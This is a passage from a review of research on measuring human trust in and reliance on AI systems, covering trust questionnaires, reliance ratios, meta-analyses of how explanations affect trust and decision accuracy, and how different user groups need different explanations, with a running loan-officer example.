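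But the statistical evidence for two dimensions is weaker than it looks, because all the distrust items on the scale are worded negatively and all the trust items positively. Some people misread or skim over negative statements, which can make those items group together even if they measure the same thing as the rest. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could explain their result, but they still think there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. A better test would include negatively worded trust items, such as "I lack confidence in the system", and check whether they group with the trust items or the distrust items.

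The CSIRO researchers also found two factors, but they mention the same problem with wording and still consider the overall score a sound measure of trust. They are probably right if the goal is to detect whether people prefer a good system to a terrible one. Separate scores seem safer for research on explanations, because an explanation that shows where a model fails could raise both trust and distrust, and a combined score might not change.

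### Whether the items match the definition

A reliable questionnaire can still measure something other than what the researchers meant by trust. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this problem in 45 articles selected from 1,283. Thirteen gave no clear definition of trust, and another thirteen started from the definition by Mayer and colleagues.

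The review sorted definitions of trust and questionnaire items into cognitive ones (such as competence and reliability) and affective ones (such as care and benevolence). All but two articles measured at least one cognitive attribute, and 24 measured affective ones. Four acknowledged an affective side in their definition but used only cognitive items. If one of these studies found that a warmly worded explanation had no effect on trust, the reason might be that its questionnaire didn't cover affective trust.

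Apart from such cases, Aquilino and colleagues found that definitions and questionnaire items mostly matched. The field as a whole may do worse, because the review included only journal articles that used questionnaires with more than one item. This excluded conference papers, where much of the research on explainable AI appears, and single-question measures, which are the hardest to match to any definition. The review's two categories are also broad, so a study could count as coherent even if it defined trust as willingness to be vulnerable and then asked only whether the system was competent.

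### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Behavioural measures avoid the problem of what people mean by "trust", but they have their own problems. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the system's. It can be high even when the person doesn't rely on the system. If a loan officer never looks at the output of the lender's model but reaches the same conclusion on 75 of 100 applications, the agreement rate is 75 per cent.

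To tell whether the system's advice influenced a person or they would have given the same answer anyway, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer.

For numerical judgments, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

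If an officer first estimates the risk of default at 10 per cent, the model estimates 30 and the officer settles on 15, the weight is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted it completely. The measure doesn't work when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero.

None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was good. An officer who always switches to the model's advice has a switch rate of 100%, but also adopts every mistake the model makes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore distinguishes measures of reliance from measures of appropriate reliance. It reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and identifies three approaches.

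Ten of the experiments compared only the advice with the final decision. This method counts accepting wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance. But it also counts an officer as overreliant if they had already wrongly refused an applicant before seeing the model's refusal, even though the model changed nothing. Another ten experiments also considered the person's first answer, given before seeing the advice, using the two ratios described below. The last two measured whether the system's influence left people better or worse off, an approach that its proponents call technology dominance.

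### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

When advice and a first answer disagree and one of them is right, there are two ways to do well. People can give up a wrong answer for right advice, or keep a right answer despite wrong advice. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues defined a ratio for each. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas, which in words are:

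relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who relied on the system perfectly would score 1 on both. Neither includes cases where the person's first answer and the system's advice are both right or both wrong.

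Suppose a loan officer disagrees with the model about 40 applications. The model is right about 30 of them and the officer is right about the other 10. The officer decides on one set of applications without explanations and on a comparable set with them.

| | Cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrong at first, model right: officer switches | 30 | 18 (0.6) | 24 (0.8) |
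| Officer right at first, model wrong: officer holds firm | 10 | 4 (0.4) | 2 (0.2) |
| Correct final decisions | 40 | 22 | 26 |

The explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 22 to 26 but halve the officer's resistance to bad advice. A study that reported only accuracy would show the improvement and miss the lost resistance. As with any explanation that simply persuades, the total rises only because the model is right in most of its disagreements with the officer.

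Without explanations, the officer switches to the model's answer in 60 per cent of cases when the model is right and in 60 per cent when it is wrong. With explanations, both figures are 80 per cent, so the officer is more willing to follow the model but no better at telling when it is right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up how often people rely on a model with whether they rely on it in the right cases, and propose measuring the two separately. A simple version of their approach can be applied to this example. Without explanations, the officer switches 24 times. If all 24 switches had been in cases where the model was right, 34 decisions would have been correct. So of the 18 mistakes, 6 come from switching too rarely and 12 from switching in the wrong cases. With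 explanations, the officer switches 32 times, and the best use of those switches would give 38 correct decisions. Of the 14 remaining mistakes, 2 come from switching too often and 12 again come from switching in the wrong cases.

Similar patterns occur in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The sizes of both effects were very uncertain, with plausible values ranging from around 1 percentage point or less to more than 20.

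*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why a combined score can mislead. Adding explanations raised the study's overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

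### What the ratios leave out

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for a first answer before showing the advice. The ratios require this, but many real tools don't ask for a first answer. A loan officer, for example, may well see the score before reading the rest of the file. People who have already given an answer might defend it, or might at least have thought about the case, so the ratios could overstate how well people resist bad advice at work.

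The ratios can also make user groups look different when they aren't. Suppose a novice is wrong at first about 20 of 40 applications, including many easy ones, while a specialist is wrong about only 5, all of them difficult. Relative AI reliance would then be based on mostly easy corrections for the novice and a few hard ones for the specialist. If the specialist switched less often, the harder cases might be the reason. With only 5 cases, a single decision also changes the specialist's ratio by 0.2. Researchers who compare groups should report the counts and, if possible, use cases that both groups find about equally hard.

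Even "overreliance" can be calculated in different ways. In the example without explanations, the officer abandons a right answer for wrong advice 6 times, which is 60 per cent of the 10 cases in which this could happen. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides by all initial disagreements instead, which gives 15 per cent. Both figures are correct, but someone who compared them across two studies would think that one group was four times as gullible as the other.

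Finally, all these measures need a right answer. That is reasonable for a loan, which is either repaid or not, though the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A right answer is much harder to define for a chatbot's draft of a letter, which people can accept in part, rewrite or use as inspiration. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have barely explored how to measure appropriate reliance on this kind of output.

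### Why answers and behaviour differ

People who say they rely on an AI system tend to follow its advice more often, but the link is only moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between self-reported reliance and following the AI's advice was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed it. The correlation between self-reported reliance and using the AI's explanations was weaker, at 0.26.

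Part of the gap arises because questionnaires measure trust in the system in general, while each decision concerns a particular case. An officer can sincerely report high trust and still reject the model's score for an applicant whose payslips are obviously out of date. Decisions also depend on how much people trust themselves. Visser and colleagues cite research in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than their own abilities. Two officers with the same trust score could therefore behave differently if one has twenty years of experience and the other started last week.

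Reliance also depends on effort and circumstances. An officer with eighty files to finish by Friday may follow a model they consider mediocre because checking each score takes ten minutes. People may also not know how much they rely on a system, especially if its advice affects what they notice in the file. If a study includes only a few decisions, chance alone will weaken the correlation between behaviour and any other measure.

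A questionnaire can't replace a behavioural measure, even when the two are highly correlated. In the loan example, a trust score might perfectly predict the rise in the officer's switch rate from 60 to 80 per cent, but it wouldn't show that the officer was following more bad advice. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why people behave as they do. If an officer ignores the model, the answers can help show whether the officer doubts its accuracy, thinks it unfair or finds it slow.

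### One session with nothing at stake

Trust requires having something to lose, but in many experiments participants lose nothing if the AI is wrong. Scharowski and colleagues showed people videos of AI systems and asked how risky the videos seemed. The chatbot that answered correctly scored about 8 out of 100, so the situation hardly involved trust under the definition the researchers adopted. The self-driving car that failed scored 89, but the viewers were not in danger themselves.

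Low stakes can change behaviour too. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people overrely on AI less when a correct answer is worth the effort of checking. A crowd worker who earns the same for any answer has little reason to read an explanation closely, so these experiments may understate how much explanations can help a careful professional. They may also overstate it, because explanations are new to participants, while a loan officer will see thousands of them. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

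Participants are rarely the people who would use the system. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 recruited lay users or crowd workers and about 45 per cent used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of building one, which lets researchers control exactly when the advice is wrong but can produce mistakes that no real system would make.

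A single session also misses how trust develops. Hoffman and colleagues describe a cautious user who gains justified trust from a good explanation, then sees the system make a mistake that no human would make and stops believing anything it produces. More explanations and experience may eventually bring the user back to an appropriate level of trust. The result of a questionnaire given after an hour would depend on which of these stages the user had reached. Affective trust is probably even harder to measure because, as Aquilino and colleagues note, people have little time to form a bond with a system during a short task. In studies that use written scenarios, participants have to imagine the whole experience.

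### Comparing scores between groups

Research on tailoring has to compare people with different backgrounds, and a trust score can mean different things in different groups. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. A simplified formula for a person's answer to one item shows what can go wrong:

answer = starting point + weight × trust

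The starting point, or intercept, is how high people's answers tend to be regardless of their trust. The weight, or loading, is how strongly their answers depend on their trust.

Suppose people in two countries have the same trust in a model, 5 on some underlying scale, and the weight is 0.8 in both. In the first country the starting point is 1, so the average answer is 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. In the second, people avoid strong statements and the starting point is 0.4, so the average answer is 0.4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4. A researcher who compared the averages would wrongly report that people in the second country trust AI less, when they only answer questionnaires with more reserve.

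Unequal weights are worse for research on explanations. Suppose novices and data scientists rate the statement "The outputs of the tool are very predictable". Novices take it to mean that they can trust the tool, and their weight is 0.8. Data scientists take it partly to mean that the same input always gives the same output, and their weight is 0.4. If an explanation raises trust by 1 in both groups, the novices' answers rise by 0.8 and the data scientists' by 0.4. This looks like an interaction effect, and a team might conclude that data scientists need a different explanation, even though the explanation worked equally well for both groups and the difference came from the questionnaire.

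Age can cause similar trouble if, for example, older and younger people think of different systems when a question mentions "AI". Before comparing averages between groups, researchers need to show that both the weights and the starting points are the same, or correct for the differences. If they only want to compare how much an explanation changes trust in each group, equal weights are enough, because a constant difference in starting points cancels out. This assumes that the explanation doesn't also change how people use the scale.

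Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* that many existing scales for trust in AI haven't been consistently tested for invariance. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) reports partial invariance across countries for one scale and treats this as sufficient for studying how trust relates to other variables. This is reasonable, but ranking countries by their average trust would require stronger evidence of invariance.

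The two validation studies of the scale by Jian and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, through the same online platform, so they can't show whether the scale works the same way elsewhere. Aquilino and colleagues reviewed 45 articles from Europe, East Asia, South Asia and the Americas, and suggest that cultural values may affect both how people form trust and how they express it. Pooling scores from these articles would mix differences in trust with differences in how people answer questions.

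### Profiles of trust in generative AI

Sun and colleagues wanted a scale for systems that people talk to, such as chatbots, because they thought existing scales focused too much on whether a tool works. They collected items from earlier scales of trust in technology and in people, and added material from interviews. Their analysis of 1,546 survey responses from China and the United States suggested four factors: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. They checked these factors with another 1,426 responses.

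Benevolence and integrity formed a single factor, as they effectively did in *The persuasive power of large language models*. This makes it more likely that people don't separate the two when they judge AI. Perceived risk formed its own factor, which fits the view that worry about a system is more than a lack of trust in it. For example, a patient may trust a surgeon completely and still consider the operation dangerous.

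The team then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their scores. The analysis produced six profiles with different combinations of trust and perceived risk. An average would hide such differences, because someone who finds a chatbot pleasant but incompetent could have the same average as someone who finds it cold but accurate.

These profiles are based on survey answers, not on how people used explanations, so they can't show that people with different profiles need different ones. The first person might not need evidence of accuracy more than the second does, for example, and the second might not need a friendlier tone. The method is also designed to divide people into groups, and it can do so even when the real differences are gradual.

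## What explanations do to trust and reliance on average

People who get explanations from an AI system tend to trust it a little more, and in most experiments they follow its advice more often. Their decisions improve much less, partly because they often follow more of the bad advice too. These are averages, and results differ a lot between studies.

### The correlation between explainability and trust

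Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, made the broadest estimate for trust. They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust, and selected 90 studies from 1,305 records. They then combined the results with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation varies from study to study and estimates its average. The average was 0.196, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.194.)

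A correlation of 0.196 means that the two measures share just under 4 per cent of their variation (the correlation squared). That would still be a respectable result for an experiment. If half the participants got explanations and half didn't, this correlation would mean that trust was about 0.4 standard deviations higher with explanations. The average person with explanations would then trust the system more than roughly two thirds of the people without them. Atf and Lewis did not limit their analysis to experiments, though, so this conversion only gives a sense of scale.

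The narrow confidence interval shows how precisely the average correlation is known, but it does not show how much the correlation varies between settings. According to the heterogeneity test, about 78 per cent of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. The true correlations have an estimated variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If they follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. For a lender that adds explanations to its scoring model, explainability and trust could therefore be almost unrelated, or their relationship could be nearly twice as strong as average.

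Some of this variation is unsurprising because the studies cover different things. Seventeen focused on data governance and ethics, 22 on transparency and bias, and 18 on interface design. "Explainability" could mean SHAP attributions, a model simple enough to read directly, or an interactive dashboard. Sixty studies measured trust with questionnaires, and 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews. The second number is puzzling because the selection rules excluded qualitative studies that did not report statistics. Atf and Lewis don't explain how interviews produced correlations. They also focused mainly on non-generative systems, so their average is weak evidence about chatbots.

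### Why the correlation doesn't show that explanations raise trust

Explainability and trust can be correlated even if explanations have no effect on trust. In a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. Physicians who like technology may rate both highly. Trust may also come first, since a loan officer who already trusts a model may be more patient with its explanations and find them clearer. Or more accurate systems may come with better explanations, in which case people could be responding to the accuracy.

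Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated the figures, but it did little to change their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted the tool largely because they knew that researchers had built it, not a company seeking profit. A survey might well have found that residents who rated the explanation highly also trusted the tool, even though the explanation wasn't the main reason they trusted it.

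To find out whether adding an explanation raises trust, researchers have to randomly assign people to use the same system with or without explanations.

### Trust among clinicians

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) is a review of studies of practising clinicians. Of the 778 articles screened, only ten measured the effect of explanations on trust. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that trust could go up or down depending on the explanation.

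This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and most of these were weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten. One study had only two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. The survey from Taiwan counts as one of the five positive results, despite the problems with correlations described above. In another of the five, 70 per cent of pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10 per cent disagreed. But people are not very good at knowing what changed their minds, and a question like this encourages them to agree out of politeness. By contrast, a study that showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without explanatory annotations found little or no effect on trust.

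The two mixed results are more informative, because the researchers also looked at what clinicians did with the explanations. In the first, physicians and pharmacists in cancer care often skipped explanations that they found redundant, too complex or too slow to read. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already thought. In the second, 41 practitioners who prescribed chemotherapy were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations. The explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations, so a rise in trust would have been a bad sign.

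### The path from explanation to outcome

An explanation affects a decision through several steps. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 experiments and organises them by these steps. The steps come from a model in psychology in which a stimulus affects a person's internal state, which affects their response, which has consequences.

In the loan example, the stimulus is the list of attributions beside a score. The officer judges the explanation itself, including whether it is clear and contains enough information. That judgment shapes the officer's view of the whole system, including how far to trust it and how tiring it is to use. The officer then accepts or overrules the score, and the lender ends up with a good or a bad loan. Reinhard and colleagues add that the officer's characteristics and the task can affect this process.

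Separating the direct effect of explanations on trust from their indirect effects helps explain why studies can seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, explanations had no direct effect on trust but affected it indirectly, through how good people thought the justification was and how transparent they found the system. If some officers find the attributions helpful and others confusing, the average effect on trust could be close to zero even though the explanation affected nearly everyone.

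Reinhard and colleagues report that explanations often increased trust, though a few experiments found no effect and a few found a decrease. Explanations were especially likely to add nothing or to reduce trust when the system's accuracy was low or medium, which is arguably what they should do. Most experiments found that explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice. Only a small portion measured how well people did the task, and their results conflicted. Researchers often overlooked whether people could detect errors.

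The review used the framework to sort findings, but did not test it as a causal model or pool effect sizes. Even the sorting involves judgment. For example, Reinhard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naiseh and colleagues as showing that people rely too much on AI when they get no explanations. But Rosenbacke and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same study of chemotherapy prescribing, report that explanations made people more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations.

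### Following right and wrong advice alike

Before chatbots became common, researchers often found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI system even when it was wrong. Most of this research used models built for one narrow task. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible reasons. People may not read explanations closely and may judge them by how fluent or expert they sound. They may also assume that a system that explains itself must be trustworthy, or lack the knowledge to spot a mistake.

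Kim and colleagues tested whether this also happens with language models. They gave 308 people in the United States difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw answers from a fictional AI, half of them wrong. The answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as the AI.

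| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with the AI's right answers by 11 percentage points and with its wrong answers by 4.6. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10, so they helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that 10-point drop, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent.

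People who saw only the answer agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to be the more plausible ones. With easier questions, people would probably catch more mistakes.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Without an explanation or sources, people said they would ask one about 65 per cent of the wrong answers. With an explanation, this fell to about 28 per cent, almost the same as for right answers. People were also more confident in their final answers when they had seen an explanation, whether or not the AI was right. For a chatbot, the drop in follow-up questions might be more harmful than the small rise in agreement, because asking another question is one of the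 main ways to discover a mistake.

Some explanations did reveal that the AI was wrong. In the example about Brazil, the wrong response answered "yes" but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. This part of the evidence is weaker because the contradictions arose by chance in three questions and the researchers did not assign them at random.

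The wrong explanations were also somewhat artificial, since Kim and colleagues produced them by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. The explanations differ from SHAP attributions because they give reasons to believe an answer and don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. An unfaithful explanation could still be a good argument for a true answer, so the experiment tests how people respond to arguments more than to information about a model.

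### Evidence that people can easily check

People rarely check sources when it takes effort. When Kim and colleagues' participants had links, they clicked on at least one in only 22 to 28 per cent of cases. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made checking easier by putting two documents that the AI had used one click away in the same window. Its 208 participants evaluated the AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI got wrong.

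The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group saw an explanation of the verdict, the second saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Participants could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

Overall, people used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates and had no detectable effect on trust. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to overreliance when people have access to the evidence.

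This result limits the older finding but doesn't really contradict it. People who saw an explanation of the verdict used 39.5 per cent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 35.5 per cent for people who saw no explanation. This 4-point difference is nearly as large as the 4.6 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Warren and colleagues recruited only enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed one this small. People who saw an explanation of certainty used fewer of the wrong verdicts, 32.1 per cent, but that difference could also be chance.

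Participants checked less when they had an explanation. Those without one opened 83 per cent of the documents, or at least were more likely to open all of them, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations. People seem to have treated the explanation as a partial substitute for the evidence. That did little harm here, but it could do more if the evidence were long or hard to reach and people read only a persuasive summary.

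The task may also have made it easy to reject bad advice. In early trials, participants had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore asked them to decide whether to use the AI's verdict instead, and added a five-minute limit. Participants who asked for more research didn't have to do any, whereas a loan officer who sets aside a score has to spend time on the file.

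*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment on three other ways of making people more careful. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test or estimated quantities from images, with advice from a language model. Some saw a permanent warning not to rely on the model, some saw highlighting on words the model had low confidence in, and others got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but the methods generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people even became more confident after relying on the model badly.

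### Whether decisions improve

If explanations make people follow both good and bad advice, the overall effect on their decisions could be small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between options, such as judging a review genuine or fake. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that explainable AI improved performance, but it covered only nine articles.

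Haag found that people who got AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who got no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) than people who got the same kind of advice without explanations. Suppose loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Advice with explanations would then raise their accuracy by about 5 points over working alone, but the explanations would account for less than 1 of those points. A company that compared its explained system with no system at all could therefore mistake the benefit of the predictions for a benefit of the explanations.

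Even the small benefit may be partly due to bias in the studies. It was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. Haag didn't find this pattern when comparing explained advice with no help, so the evidence that AI advice helps is much stronger than the evidence that explaining it adds to the benefit.

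Haag also compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example, and found no significant difference between their average effects. This makes it harder to argue that explanations would work if designers picked the right type. Different types could still suit different people, because such differences can cancel out in an average.

### Why the results differ

Whether explanations help probably depends on the task, although most of the evidence comes from comparing different studies. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. The maps sometimes helped, but they often made no difference or made people perform worse. Benefits were less common when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI. This makes sense because a saliency map gives information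 about the model. It can help a developer see that a classifier is looking at the wrong part of a scan without helping a doctor decide whether the scan shows a tumour. Haag left out studies in which participants had to predict the model's output, so the estimate of 0.09 mainly covers tasks where explanations seem to help less.

Researchers have rarely tested the role of the task directly. Reinhard and colleagues found that experimenters focused much less on the context of the task than on the characteristics of users. A good test would be to give the same people the same explanations for two different tasks.

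The AI's error rate matters too because, as in the loan example, explanations that simply persuade people to agree with the AI help only if it is right often enough. Kim and colleagues' AI was wrong half the time, far more often than most systems people would choose to use. At that rate, their participants would get 52.6 per cent of the questions right with sources alone and 51.5 per cent with sources and explanations, so adding explanations slightly reduces accuracy. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time and people agreed with it at the same rates as before, the figures would be 69.2 and 74.2 per cent. Explanations would start to help once the AI was right about 57 per cent of the time.

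This calculation is rough, since people would probably trust a more accurate AI more and agree with it at different rates. But it shows that two experiments could find opposite effects on performance even if explanations influenced people in the same way. The experiments by Kim et al. and Warren et al. both kept the share of wrong answers at half, so neither shows how reliance changes with the error rate.

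The effort needed to check is another plausible reason. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people have limited time and attention, and may accept an AI's output without checking when a task demands too much of them. This fits the clinicians who skipped slow or complicated explanations. It also fits the fact that Kim and colleagues' participants mostly ignored the links they were given, while Warren and colleagues' participants mostly opened the documents. But the two experiments also differed in their questions, their participants' choices and their time limits. Kim and colleagues did show, by random assignment, that giving people a way to check reduces overreliance, but neither team varied how hard the checking was.

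People's existing beliefs can also distort what they learn from explanations. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer and colleagues (2023) found in experiments that feature-based explanations changed how much weight people gave to different information and how they understood the problem. These changes were subject to confirmation bias, so misconceptions could persist and even build up. An officer who thinks people who change jobs are unreliable might remember every attribution that counts a short work history against an applicant and overlook the cases where it hardly mattered. The effects also carried over to related decisions, which an experiment on a single task would miss.

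The stakes may also matter, but the evidence is thin. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried out a model that suggests treatments. The psychologists said the explanations helped them trust the model, but only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview. These are the psychologists' own impressions, and they can't establish how explanations would affect them in riskier cases, because the study had no group without explanations and didn't compare low and high stakes.

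Finally, the participants differ. Kim and colleagues and Warren and colleagues recruited members of the public online, while Rosenbacke and colleagues looked only at clinicians. These groups also did different tasks with different systems, so comparing their results can't show whether expertise matters. The X-ray study with 223 physicians avoids this problem because everyone reviewed the same kind of images. Annotations significantly improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians (p = 0.042) but not that of radiologists (p = 0.12). These p-values are quite close, and similar effects in both groups could easily have produced them, so this result isn't good evidence that explanations help non-specialists more.

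## How user groups differ in what they need from an explanation

Groups of people can differ in which explanations they want, how well they understand the same explanation, and which explanation works best for them. These differences are easy to confuse. Suppose a lender tests a chart showing how much each factor contributed to a loan decision. Loan officers answer 85 per cent of the questions about it correctly and applicants answer 55 per cent, so officers understand it better. If a written version raises these scores to 90 and 75 per cent, the lender should give both groups the text. If the text raises applicants' score to 75 per cent but lowers officers' to 80, the lender should give applicants the text and let officers keep the chart. Applicants might say they prefer the chart in both cases, but they would understand their refusal better from the text.

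### Dividing people by role

Researchers who argue that people need different explanations usually list stakeholder groups, meaning people with the same role towards a system. Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) examined 410 articles and described five groups in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

| Group | Examples | Why they want explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and product owners | Data scientists, developers, analysts | To keep the product efficient and improve it |
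| Professional users | Physicians, judges, loan officers | To trust the model and gain insight from it |
| People affected by decisions | Patients, accused people, loan applicants | To understand the decision and check that it is fair |
| Regulators | EU and US authorities, New York City Council | To enforce the law and protect users' rights |
| Managers | Managers, executive boards | To assess compliance and understand how the company uses AI |

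The list is a sensible starting point, and a lender that has only written explanations for its developers would learn from it. But Ali and colleagues compiled the groups and motives from the literature and did not test explanations on the five groups, so the list is evidence about what people are likely to want.

Some of the motives are also debatable. Managers and regulators both want to check compliance, and the same report might satisfy them. Professional users supposedly want explanations so they can trust the model, but a loan officer should want to find out whether to trust it, which requires information about its mistakes as well as the reasons for its outputs.

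### Separating what people know from what they want to do

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that defining users by role mixes up what a person knows with what that person is trying to do. Model builders, for example, usually know a lot about machine learning and want to find faults. An auditor may want to find the same faults without having the same knowledge.

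"Beyond Expertise and Roles" argues against placing people on a single scale from novice to expert, and instead distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge is textbook theory, instrumental knowledge is skill with tools, and personal knowledge comes from experience and includes a person's values. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data (such as lending) or the wider setting in which people use the system. For example, neither a loan officer nor an applicant is simply a novice, because the officer might know which documents prove an income, while the applicant knows that the loan on file was paid off in March.

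The other half of the scheme describes needs at three levels. The long-term goals are to understand a model and to build trust in it. Below them are seven shorter-term objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- checking that it complies with rules
- deciding how to act on its output
- justifying an action to someone else
- finding out how it uses personal data
- learning about the subject
- contesting a decision.

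The lowest level consists of tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. If an explanation shows that the lender's score is unreliable for people with irregular incomes, a loan officer can use it to decide whether to follow the score, and an applicant can use it to contest a refusal.

Applied to the refused loan, the scheme shows why a job title predicts needs poorly.

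| Person | Relevant knowledge | What the person wants to do | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer reading the file | Lending practice | Decide whether to follow the score | Attributions and the model's record with similar applicants |
| The same officer, phoning the applicant | Lending practice | Justify the refusal | The main reason, in plain words |
| Applicant who drives a taxi | Their own finances | Contest the refusal | The data the lender used and how it affected the score |
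| Applicant who is a data scientist | Machine learning and their own finances | Get approved next time | A counterfactual |
| Debt adviser helping the taxi driver | Lending rules | Contest the refusal | The data the lender used and how it affected the score |

The officer needs two different explanations in one morning. The data scientist probably understands the model better than the officer does, but needs the same counterfactual as any other applicant to get a loan next year. The debt adviser needs the same explanation as the taxi driver, despite not being affected by the decision. Suresh and colleagues add that people's needs change as they get used to a system, even if their job stays the same.

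The researchers tested the scheme on 58 papers about explanation systems or their users, and report that it could describe the people and needs in all of them. They found people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning in 23 of the papers, but people with personal knowledge of it, such as an intuition for how a network behaves, in only two. This shows that the scheme is flexible and that researchers have paid little attention to some kinds of knowledge, but not that the scheme can predict which explanation will help someone. The scheme has nine combinations of knowledge and subject, each paired with seven objectives. That makes 63 cases, and one person can fit several of them, so a lender would do better to ask applicants what they want to do than to work out which cases they fit.

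They consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete unless it also covers the social setting, such as redlining (the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods) or the trouble people with criminal records have finding work. This history could matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether the lender's data is fair. But it explains why the data looks as it does, rather than what produced one applicant's score, and it needs separate evidence. An applicant who read both explanations in one letter might conclude that the model had used their neighbourhood when it hadn't.

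### Lay and expert readers

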